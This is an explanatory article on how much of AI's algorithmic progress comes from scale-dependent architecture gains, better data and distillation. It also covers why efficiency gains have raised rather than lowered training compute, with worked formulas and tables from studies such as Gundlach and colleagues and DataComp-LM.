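### Most single changes save little

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They tried several learning rates for each variant, then measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

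| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | below 1.05× |

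The gains overlap. Undoing the changes to rescaling, position encoding, activation function and schedule together produces something close to the original 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as this early one, but the measured gain was 1.33. The same overlap explains why the whole path from LSTM to modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9 instead of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may perform worse there than in the original Model T, so the test overstates the newer engine's value.

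The size of the overlap depends on the measurement method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which removes much of the first discrepancy but none of the second.

Even with generous allowances for changes that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test, the small-scale gains fall far short of 22,000. For those changes, they took rough values from other studies: 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the small-scale gain of 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

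### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

An LSTM keeps only a running summary of earlier text. A Transformer can access each earlier token directly, and in training it processes a whole passage at once.

To see how the two designs scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to each design's best results. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

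By contrast, early and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as each other when compute grew, and so did Transformers trained with AdamW and those trained with plain gradient descent.

A little algebra shows why the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widens. Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^(−p) for the old method with compute C, and a′ × C′^(−q) for the new method with compute C′. The two methods do equally well when

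a × C^(−p) = a′ × C′^(−q)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C / C′ = (a / a′)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, each method is a straight line, and the new method's line is steeper when q is larger, so the horizontal distance between the lines increases.

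The fitted values were as follows.

| Design | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

For the switch from LSTM to early Transformer, 1 − p/q = 1 − 0.067/0.089, or about 0.25. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

It is often more useful to start from the compute of an actual Transformer and ask how much an LSTM would have needed to match it. In terms of C′, the gain is

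(a / a′)^(1/p) × C′^(q/p − 1)

The exponent is now 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

The last row uses the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. Many models used far more. At GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same formula gives a gain of about 16,000.

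### An account of the gains up to 2023

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM.

| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Their product is about 1,300, close to the 1,400 in the last row of the previous table. It appears as two factors because Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers first trained Transformers with the wrong balance of parameters and data, and so missed part of the benefit. The 2.6 combines the measured gain of 1.33 with the assumed factor of 2 for mixtures of experts.

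The paper's formula implies that correcting the balance saved almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, the formula uses the rounded Chinchilla values that exaggerated GPT-3's waste. With the refitted values, the correction is a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3.7, which lowers the total to about 2,200 and barely changes the shares.

The total has changed a lot between versions, while the shares have been much steadier. The first version put the total at 6,930. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives that figure, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. The first version also extended the calculation to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its estimate of the compute frontier in 2025. The two changes accounted for 91% of the gains at that scale, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*.

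The Transformer also plays a much bigger role in the scaling runs than in the statistical studies. Ho and colleagues credited it with only about 20% of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. The scaling runs support their warning that this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

### Rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline

When gains grow with compute, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. These models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at the assumed factor of 2, so yearly progress by that comparison is zero.

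The 63% doesn't require any new inventions during those years, because compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.33 is about 1.6. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes this as continuing to benefit from a one-time switch. If Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, a study might report a tenfold algorithmic improvement over seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year, even if the algorithms hadn't changed since 2018.

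The method of Ho and colleagues could make this mistake because they fitted a constant rate to the whole period from 2012 to 2023, so a single switch that became more valuable as compute grew could raise the average. A reader doubted this in the comments, since the data include Transformers from different years with similar compute, and the method should find no progress if the later ones were no better. That would be true of a formula fitted only to Transformers. Anson Ho, the study's first author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that such methods tend to assume that gains don't depend on scale.

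### Which other improvements depend on scale?

The zero in that example depends on mixtures of experts saving the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they probably don't. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports a 17.5-billion-parameter mixture of experts that was more than seven times as efficient as its dense equivalent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the advantage grew with compute.

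The gain also depends on the model's design. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, read published experiments as showing a threefold gain when one parameter in eight is active and a sixfold gain when one in 32 is. Sparser models need more tokens per active parameter to perform best, so a comparison that gives sparse and dense models the same ratio will understate the gain. Using a sevenfold gain instead of a twofold one would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000, but the sevenfold result comes from a 2025 design, so it doesn't belong in an account of progress up to 2023.

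Sanderson and colleagues proposed the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements, which Gundlach and colleagues later tested. Sanderson's team classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and used the translation results in the paper that introduced it to estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. A small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did as well as an earlier system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ matched a group of models that took 1.2 × 10²¹.

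Their own experiments are harder to interpret. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each.

| Change | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | No | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87× | 1.35× |
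| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | No | 3.5× | 1.8× |

The two attention methods, which simplify how the model relates each token to earlier ones, improved with size, as expected. But the changes that should have helped equally at both sizes lost much of their advantage in the larger model. One result is also inconsistent with the paper's own definition of gain. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain above 1. With only two model sizes and unfinished runs, this is weak evidence for putting any particular technique in either group.

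Gains can shrink with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the speedups from new optimizers shrank as models grew, and Gundlach found that the tricks developed in the NanoGPT speedrun helped small models slightly more than larger ones. Studies of historically important methods may miss this pattern, because developers keep using the methods that still work at larger scales and forget the others.

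Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year. That total includes a factor of 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the components Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for tricks they left out. Byrnes puts methods that let models handle long passages in a separate category, and considers them probably very important but hard to quantify.

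One commenter thought this estimate was far too low and listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the paper hadn't tested. One of the paper's researchers replied that the study deliberately stopped in mid-2023. Its results therefore can't show that progress has been slow since then.

Byrnes also warns against counting engineering work twice. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilization, then buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40% on the larger cluster. If its engineers raise utilization back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But utilization is no higher than before, and the growth in training compute already includes the extra useful operations.

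### How far can the curves be extended?

The estimate for 2023 extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 65,000 times the training compute of the largest Transformer. That model had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 6ND. Ho called the similar step in the first version a heroic extrapolation of five orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. Its largest run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the calculation estimates how well an LSTM would do with more than 10²⁵, eight orders of magnitude further. Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, since an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that point, according to the fitted curve.

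Small errors in slope therefore change the estimated gain a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the coefficients fixed, which also changes the losses in the range they measured, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case. But with ranges this wide, the fact that 3,360 is within 6.5-fold of Ho and colleagues' 22,000 doesn't strongly confirm either number.

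Tuning is another weak point in the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for both designs, and checked that one layer worked better than two for the LSTM, but they took other settings mainly from earlier studies. Their Transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but they found very little research on scaling LSTMs to check their LSTM result against. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and similar effort might have found a better way to scale LSTMs.

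*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modernized LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same training compute. The gap between older LSTMs and Transformers may therefore come from the old LSTM recipe rather than from reading text one token at a time. The historical comparison is still valid, since nobody had the newer design in 2017.

The experiments don't test better data or post-training. Ho notes that AI capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Ho isn't sure that either scale dependence or better data fully explains the measured rate of progress.

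### What if compute stopped growing?

According to Forethought, the first version of the paper estimated a 21,400-fold efficiency gain by 2025 for developers who kept scaling up compute, but only a 155-fold gain for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025, so efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

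Nearly all of the 155 comes from the switch to Transformers, which can happen only once. Without it, the tested changes would have done little for a developer whose compute stayed the same. But Gundlach's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023 at the NanoGPT speedrun's scale, whereas the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations, although over-optimization for the contest may explain part of the gap. On this evidence, algorithms keep improving at a fixed scale by perhaps 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, which is slower than the usual threefold estimate.

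The difference matters for proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, a cap would soon stop being effective unless governments also restricted research on algorithms. Forethought argues that the threefold figure is too high for a world with capped compute, so a cap would stay effective for longer than people have assumed. Sanderson and colleagues emphasize that some improvements work at any scale, so hardware restrictions alone can't stop progress. Both can be right, since a cap can slow progress without stopping it.

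Algorithmic progress looks harder to hold back while compute grows. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would notice the improvement. The same reasoning suggests that a lack of compute can hide good ideas. Byrnes thinks the Chinchilla correction came late partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

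Forecasts of algorithmic progress with fixed compute could be too high or too low. Past progress at fixed scale was slower than the headline rates, which suggests that future progress would be slow too. But different improvements may become worthwhile at each new scale, so progress at 10²⁷ FLOP might not resemble progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### What this does to percentage splits

When the gain from a better algorithm grows with compute, the two interact, as in the hypothetical swap test. Any percentage split between them therefore depends on how much of the interaction is credited to each. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the early Transformer show how much that choice can change the split. The table gives effective compute relative to an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

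| | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 10,000 |
| Early Transformer | 62 | 12.9 million |

More compute alone gives a factor of 10,000, and the Transformer alone gives a factor of 62. Multiplying them gives 620,000, and a further factor of about 21 appears only when developers have both.

On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 56% of the credit if it is counted before the Transformer and 75% if it is counted after. The Shapley value averages these two results from the same four models, giving compute about two thirds of the credit.

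The split also changes with the endpoint. If developers had stopped at 10²⁰ FLOP, compute's share would have been between 45% and 60%, even with the same algorithms.

People can also reach different answers by asking how much of the improvement would disappear without each cause. On a logarithmic scale, 75% would disappear without the extra compute and 44% without the Transformer. These figures add up to 119% because both include the part of the improvement that needs both causes. Someone who credits compute with three quarters of the progress and someone who credits algorithms with nearly half could therefore both be right.

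## How much of algorithmic progress is really better data?

Better data may account for most of algorithmic progress, at least for small models. In an experiment from September 2026, six years of improvements in public training data cut the compute needed to train a small language model by a factor of 12, while six years of improvements in training recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Nobody has published such a test for models near the frontier, where developers also train on private data. Distillation, in which a larger model produces training data for a smaller one, makes the figures harder to interpret because the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

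### Why data gains end up under "algorithms"

Most studies credit algorithms with everything that compute doesn't explain, so their estimates combine at least two gains:

compute-equivalent gain = gain from a better recipe × gain from better data

If a better training recipe halves the compute needed and better data cuts the remainder to a fifth, a study will report a tenfold algorithmic gain without showing which contributed more. For this reason, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

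The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 separates better use of parameters from better use of data. But a model can get more out of each token because either the text or the training recipe is better. Their fit attributed most progress to better use of data, but they call this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

Better data can mean several things, and the 6ND formula treats them differently.

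| Change | Example | What 6ND does |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Trillions of tokens instead of billions | Counts the extra training as compute |
| Better-filtered text | Keeping the best tenth of a web crawl | Leaves out the filtering |
| Expert-written text | Worked answers from paid doctors | Leaves out the labor |
| Synthetic text | Math solutions written by a model | Leaves out the compute used to write them |
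| Distillation | A small model trained to copy a larger one's predictions | Leaves out the larger model |

Synthetic text is also a form of distillation when a different, usually stronger, model writes it.

A study's estimate of the gain from better data depends on how it measures performance. Training on worked math problems may raise a model's math score a lot but barely change its loss on Wikipedia text, the measure Ho and colleagues used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise predicts that the benefits of better data will appear in benchmarks and applications, not in loss. Recent estimates mostly use benchmarks, so better data may partly explain why they are higher than the older ones.

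### The argument that data did most of the work

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that few changes to algorithms in recent years had a massive effect. The main exception was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends heavily on data. Meanwhile, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to text aimed at the skills they wanted their models to learn, much of it synthetic or written by experts. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labeled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as Millidge could tell.

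Beren compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. Someone raised to do well in exams will score higher than an equally able person who has never seen one. Similarly, Llama 2 would probably do better than the newer Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

Qwen3 is also Beren's main example, because its design and training setup are almost the same as Llama 2's and it performs far better. But the two models also differ in compute. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion, so Qwen3-8B used about 20 times as much training compute. Beren thinks matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's data would take many times more compute than Qwen3 used, but gives no measurement and describes the post's evidence as "theoretically just vibes."

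Beren also proposed settling the question by training four models with the same compute, one for each pairing of a 2022 or 2025 recipe with 2022 or 2025 data.

### Crossing recipes with data sets

A year later, two researchers did something very similar on a small scale in the September 2026 experiment, which Gundlach and colleagues cite. They chose one public recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function and other details. The data sets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by more sophisticated methods.

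The researchers trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination of recipe and data, they looked for the best balance of model size and tokens at each budget. Some text is easier to predict, so they couldn't compare models by loss on each model's own training text. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They calculated a gain by finding the smallest budget at which the newer version matched the score an older version reached with a given budget.

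| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

Data accounts for 66% of the two separate gains when they are compared on a logarithmic scale. But the two gains multiply to 44, about three times the joint gain of 15. If both were measured from the 2019 starting point, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain when it is counted first and 52% when it is counted after the recipe. Data's share is larger than the recipe's in either order, but "about two thirds" is only a rough estimate.

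The test scores themselves showed little interaction. The researchers trained all 49 combinations at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and found that the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as interactions, since they trained each combination only once. If scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gains from independent effects like these would multiply. The joint gain is much smaller than that, which suggests that the score curves bend or that the two improvements overlap more than the 88% implies.

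Some of the results are odd. The Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers weren't surprised, because patents and code probably do little for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a coding test. The GPT-NeoX recipe also did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, despite doing better at smaller ones and reaching a lower loss on held-out text. The gains for both the Pile and the NeoX recipe rely on extrapolation.

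Tuning also affects these results. The researchers mainly tuned the learning rate, testing it at five combinations of model size and data and using a fitted formula to set it for the rest. For OLMo-2, they used Ai2's published settings. They think the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars show.

The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is far below the usual estimate of threefold. The researchers give several reasons:

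- Some recipe changes help mainly in large models or with long passages, and these models were small and read only 2,048 tokens at a time.
- They used the same tokenizer throughout, so they excluded any gains from splitting text into tokens more efficiently.
- Changes that make a model cheaper to run don't count as savings in training compute.
- Their choices for each year may not have been the best available.
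- They didn't test synthetic data, expert-written data or new sources. Most of the data sets are selections from Common Crawl, the same public archive of web pages.

For the same reasons, the experiment can't show that better data accounts for most of the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, which is threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a data gain of 1.51-fold a year is only 38% of that rate. The rest could come from recipe changes that need scale, from kinds of data the researchers didn't test, or from errors in the threefold estimate. The recipe gain also leaves out work that mainly makes larger runs possible.

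### Do data gains survive at larger scale?

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 20 tokens per parameter has about 290 million parameters and needs 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is big enough for that, but a run the size of Llama 3 405B's would have to repeat it more than 1,700 times. The experiment therefore captured little of the benefit of collecting more text, which is one of the main things developers have done since 2019.

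The researchers suspect that filtering matters less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so bad text crowds out good text, while a large one may be able to learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating a small collection dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality.

The best evidence on larger models comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which fixed the training recipe at each of five scales and varied only the data. The scales ranged from 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice the largest budget in the 2026 experiment, to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The paper ranked ten ways of selecting data with 7-billion-parameter models, using 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and compared the results with those at smaller scales. The correlation with the 7-billion-parameter results was 0.84 for the smallest models and 0.98 for models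 with 2.8 billion parameters. Data sets that do well in small tests therefore mostly do well with nearly 300 times the compute, although a correlation doesn't show whether the gain stays the same size.

Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the older collections C4, Dolma, RedPajama and RefinedWeb scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on CORE, the set of 22 tests that Karpathy later used for nanochat. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognize text resembling answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Keeping only the tenth of web documents that the classifier rated highest raised the score to 41.0. Using Wikipedia as the example of good text gave only 35.7.

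Their finished collection, DCLM-Baseline, also beat FineWeb-Edu, the educational text in Karpathy's $73 run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1, while one trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. A DCLM model trained on 280 billion tokens nearly matched Llama 2 7B on CORE and beat it by five points on MMLU, using a seventh of the compute. Part of that reduction in compute is because Llama 2 7B was trained on far more tokens than its size called for, and each extra token helps less. Adjusting both runs for this with the refitted Chinchilla formula lowers the difference to roughly fourfold.

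Gundlach and colleagues interpret the DataComp-LM results as showing that most older web data sets differ in compute efficiency by at most a factor of three, and that DCLM-Baseline gives a gain of about 10-fold. The 12-fold gain in the 2026 experiment fits this interpretation if most of it came from the stricter filtering of recent years.

Some of these gains may depend on the choice of tests. A filter that favors clear explanations will help on question-answering tests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and math. But the gains don't seem to come from leaked answers. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions and trained again, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

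Strict filtering may be practical even at the frontier. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a training run as long as Llama 3 405B's would pass through it only about four times. But gains from better data don't simply add up. Mixing in books, Wikipedia and similar sources improved models trained on C4 but made those trained on DCLM-Baseline slightly worse.

No comparable public test exists for the synthetic and expert-written data that Beren emphasizes. Ho doubts that better data fully explains the measured progress, partly because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

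### Counting the teacher's compute

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used Google's language model BERT as the "teacher" to train a "student" model with 40% fewer parameters. The student kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of BERT's training compute, an apparent 33-fold reduction.

But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. It learned from BERT's predictions, and Sanh and colleagues also gave it a head start by copying every second layer of BERT's network. Starting from random values instead lowered the average score by 3.7 points. If BERT's training counts as 1 unit of compute and n students share it equally, each student costs

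1/n + 0.03

| Treatment of BERT's training | Compute per student | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.03 | 33× |
| Shared among 100 students | 0.04 | 25× |
| Shared among 10 students | 0.13 | 7.7× |
| Charged to one student | 1.03 | none |

The right row depends on the question. A developer who can download BERT for free should leave out the compute used to train it. Someone who wants to know how much compute the whole field used should count BERT's training once, however many student models are trained from it. Using the developer's figure for the whole field makes compute that somebody else used look like algorithmic progress.

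The teacher also uses compute to produce the outputs that the student learns from. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, include this in their estimate of the total, which in simplified form is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with S for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms cover the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter student learns from the teacher's predictions on 1 trillion tokens.

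| What the count includes | FLOP | Relative to the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.2 × 10²² | 1 |
| Plus teacher's predictions | 1.8 × 10²³ | 4.3 |
| Plus teacher's training | 7.7 × 10²³ | 18 |

Even with a free teacher, the true cost in this example is more than four times what 6ND gives for the student.

Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, and the teacher served only one student, ordinary training always gave a better model for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student compute, which rose with the student's size. A better teacher didn't always produce a better student, because a student can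 learn less when the gap in ability is too large.

Reuse matters for fine-tuning as well. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the electricity used to fine-tune OLMo-2 models with and without a 32-billion-parameter teacher. For a student with 1 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning took 7.0 kilowatt-hours. Distillation took 5.9, plus 11.0 for the teacher's predictions, and the quality was about the same. Distillation therefore breaks even once ten training runs use the same set of predictions, not counting the energy used to train the teacher.

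Lambert and Luccioni calculate that 7-billion-parameter students break even sooner, after five or six runs. However, those students kept only 78% of the teacher's quality on average, compared with 90% for ordinary fine-tuning, so the saving comes with lower quality.

For today's models, training the teacher can take far more compute than distilling it into a student. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Generating that much text with R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on it takes 7.7 × 10²⁰. Training R1 itself took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as both steps together.

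Distillation saves the student model's developer much more compute on some tests than on others. On the MATH benchmark, students distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that would have needed orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA's science questions, the saving was only severalfold, which is also Epoch AI's tentative estimate for broad capabilities. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on GPQA, compared with R1's 72%.

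## If training gets more efficient, why does compute keep rising?

Compute keeps rising because developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models instead of training equally good ones with less compute. Economists call this a rebound effect. When a resource is used more efficiently, people want more of what it produces, and the extra use offsets some or all of the saving. Some research also raises compute more directly by making larger training runs possible.

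### When a saving raises the total

The physical compute a developer needs equals the effective compute it wants divided by the efficiency of its methods. If a developer uses 100 units of physical compute to get 100 units of effective compute, and its efficiency then doubles, it will need more physical compute only if it wants more than 200 units of effective compute.

| | Before | After, weak demand | After, strong demand |
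|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective compute wanted | 100 | 140 | 280 |
| Physical compute used | 100 | 70 | 140 |

Effective compute now costs the company half as much. With weak demand, the company wants 40% more of it, so it uses 30% less physical compute. With strong demand, it wants 2.8 times as much, so it uses 40% more physical compute. Physical compute rises only if demand for effective compute more than doubles.

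Economists describe the strength of this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If efficiency improves by a factor g, demand grows by g^ε, and physical compute changes by a factor of

g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

Compute therefore rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. In the example, ε is about 0.5 with weak demand and 1.5 with strong demand.

The best-known rebound effect is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. But greater efficiency doesn't always increase total resource use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which efficiency gains and rising demand almost canceled out. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centers did 6.5 times as much computation with only 6% more electricity, because efficiency rose about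 sixfold.

A similar calculation for AI training gives a high elasticity. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, the price of effective compute falls about 4.5-fold. Effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so ε would be ln 15 / ln 4.5, or 1.8. But this assumes developers bought more only because the price fell. Many would have spent more anyway after ChatGPT attracted customers and investors, so the true elasticity is probably lower and could be below 1.

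### Is more capability worth the price?

Soon after DeepSeek's models became famous, Epoch AI argued in an essay that algorithmic progress will probably increase spending on compute. It gave two reasons. The "performance effect" is that a training run of a given size produces a better model, which makes large runs more profitable. The "substitution effect" is that cheaper and better AI can replace other things businesses pay for, especially human labor.

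The performance effect depends on how much each doubling of effective compute is worth, not on scaling laws alone. Suppose each doubling makes a model worth $100 million more. An algorithm that doubles efficiency gives the developer one doubling without any extra physical compute. But the next doubling takes as much extra physical compute as before and still adds $100 million, so the developer has no new reason to enlarge the run. This is the borderline case, with an elasticity of 1. If each doubling is worth 30% more than the last, the next one adds $130 million for the same cost, which may justify a larger run. If each is worth less than the last, the developer should train with less compute.

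So the argument depends on whether further capability becomes more valuable. Epoch AI expects it to, because AI that could do most remote work would compete for the money now spent on wages. In the United States, wages and other labor income are about 60% of GDP, while spending on computing hardware is about 0.6%.

The argument fails if further capability stops being worth its price. Epoch AI gives the example of mobile phones, since someone who has one gets little use from a second. Something similar happened with computing as a whole, whose price fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on it rose from almost nothing to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper.

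Some uses of AI may already be near this point. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it isn't clear that people who use chat only in place of a search engine benefit from more intelligent models. OpenAI is trying to move its billion users toward agents, which carry out tasks for them and can make more use of a better model.

Wiesner and colleagues go further than Epoch AI and claim that reasoning models' demand for compute is virtually unbounded, because more compute keeps improving the models' answers. That doesn't follow, because a model can keep improving long after the improvements stop being worth the cost to the people paying for them.

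### DeepSeek and the forecast of falling demand

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

The figure is believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing that much arithmetic in the reported time requires 33% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which is within the usual range. Epoch AI also says that V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute.

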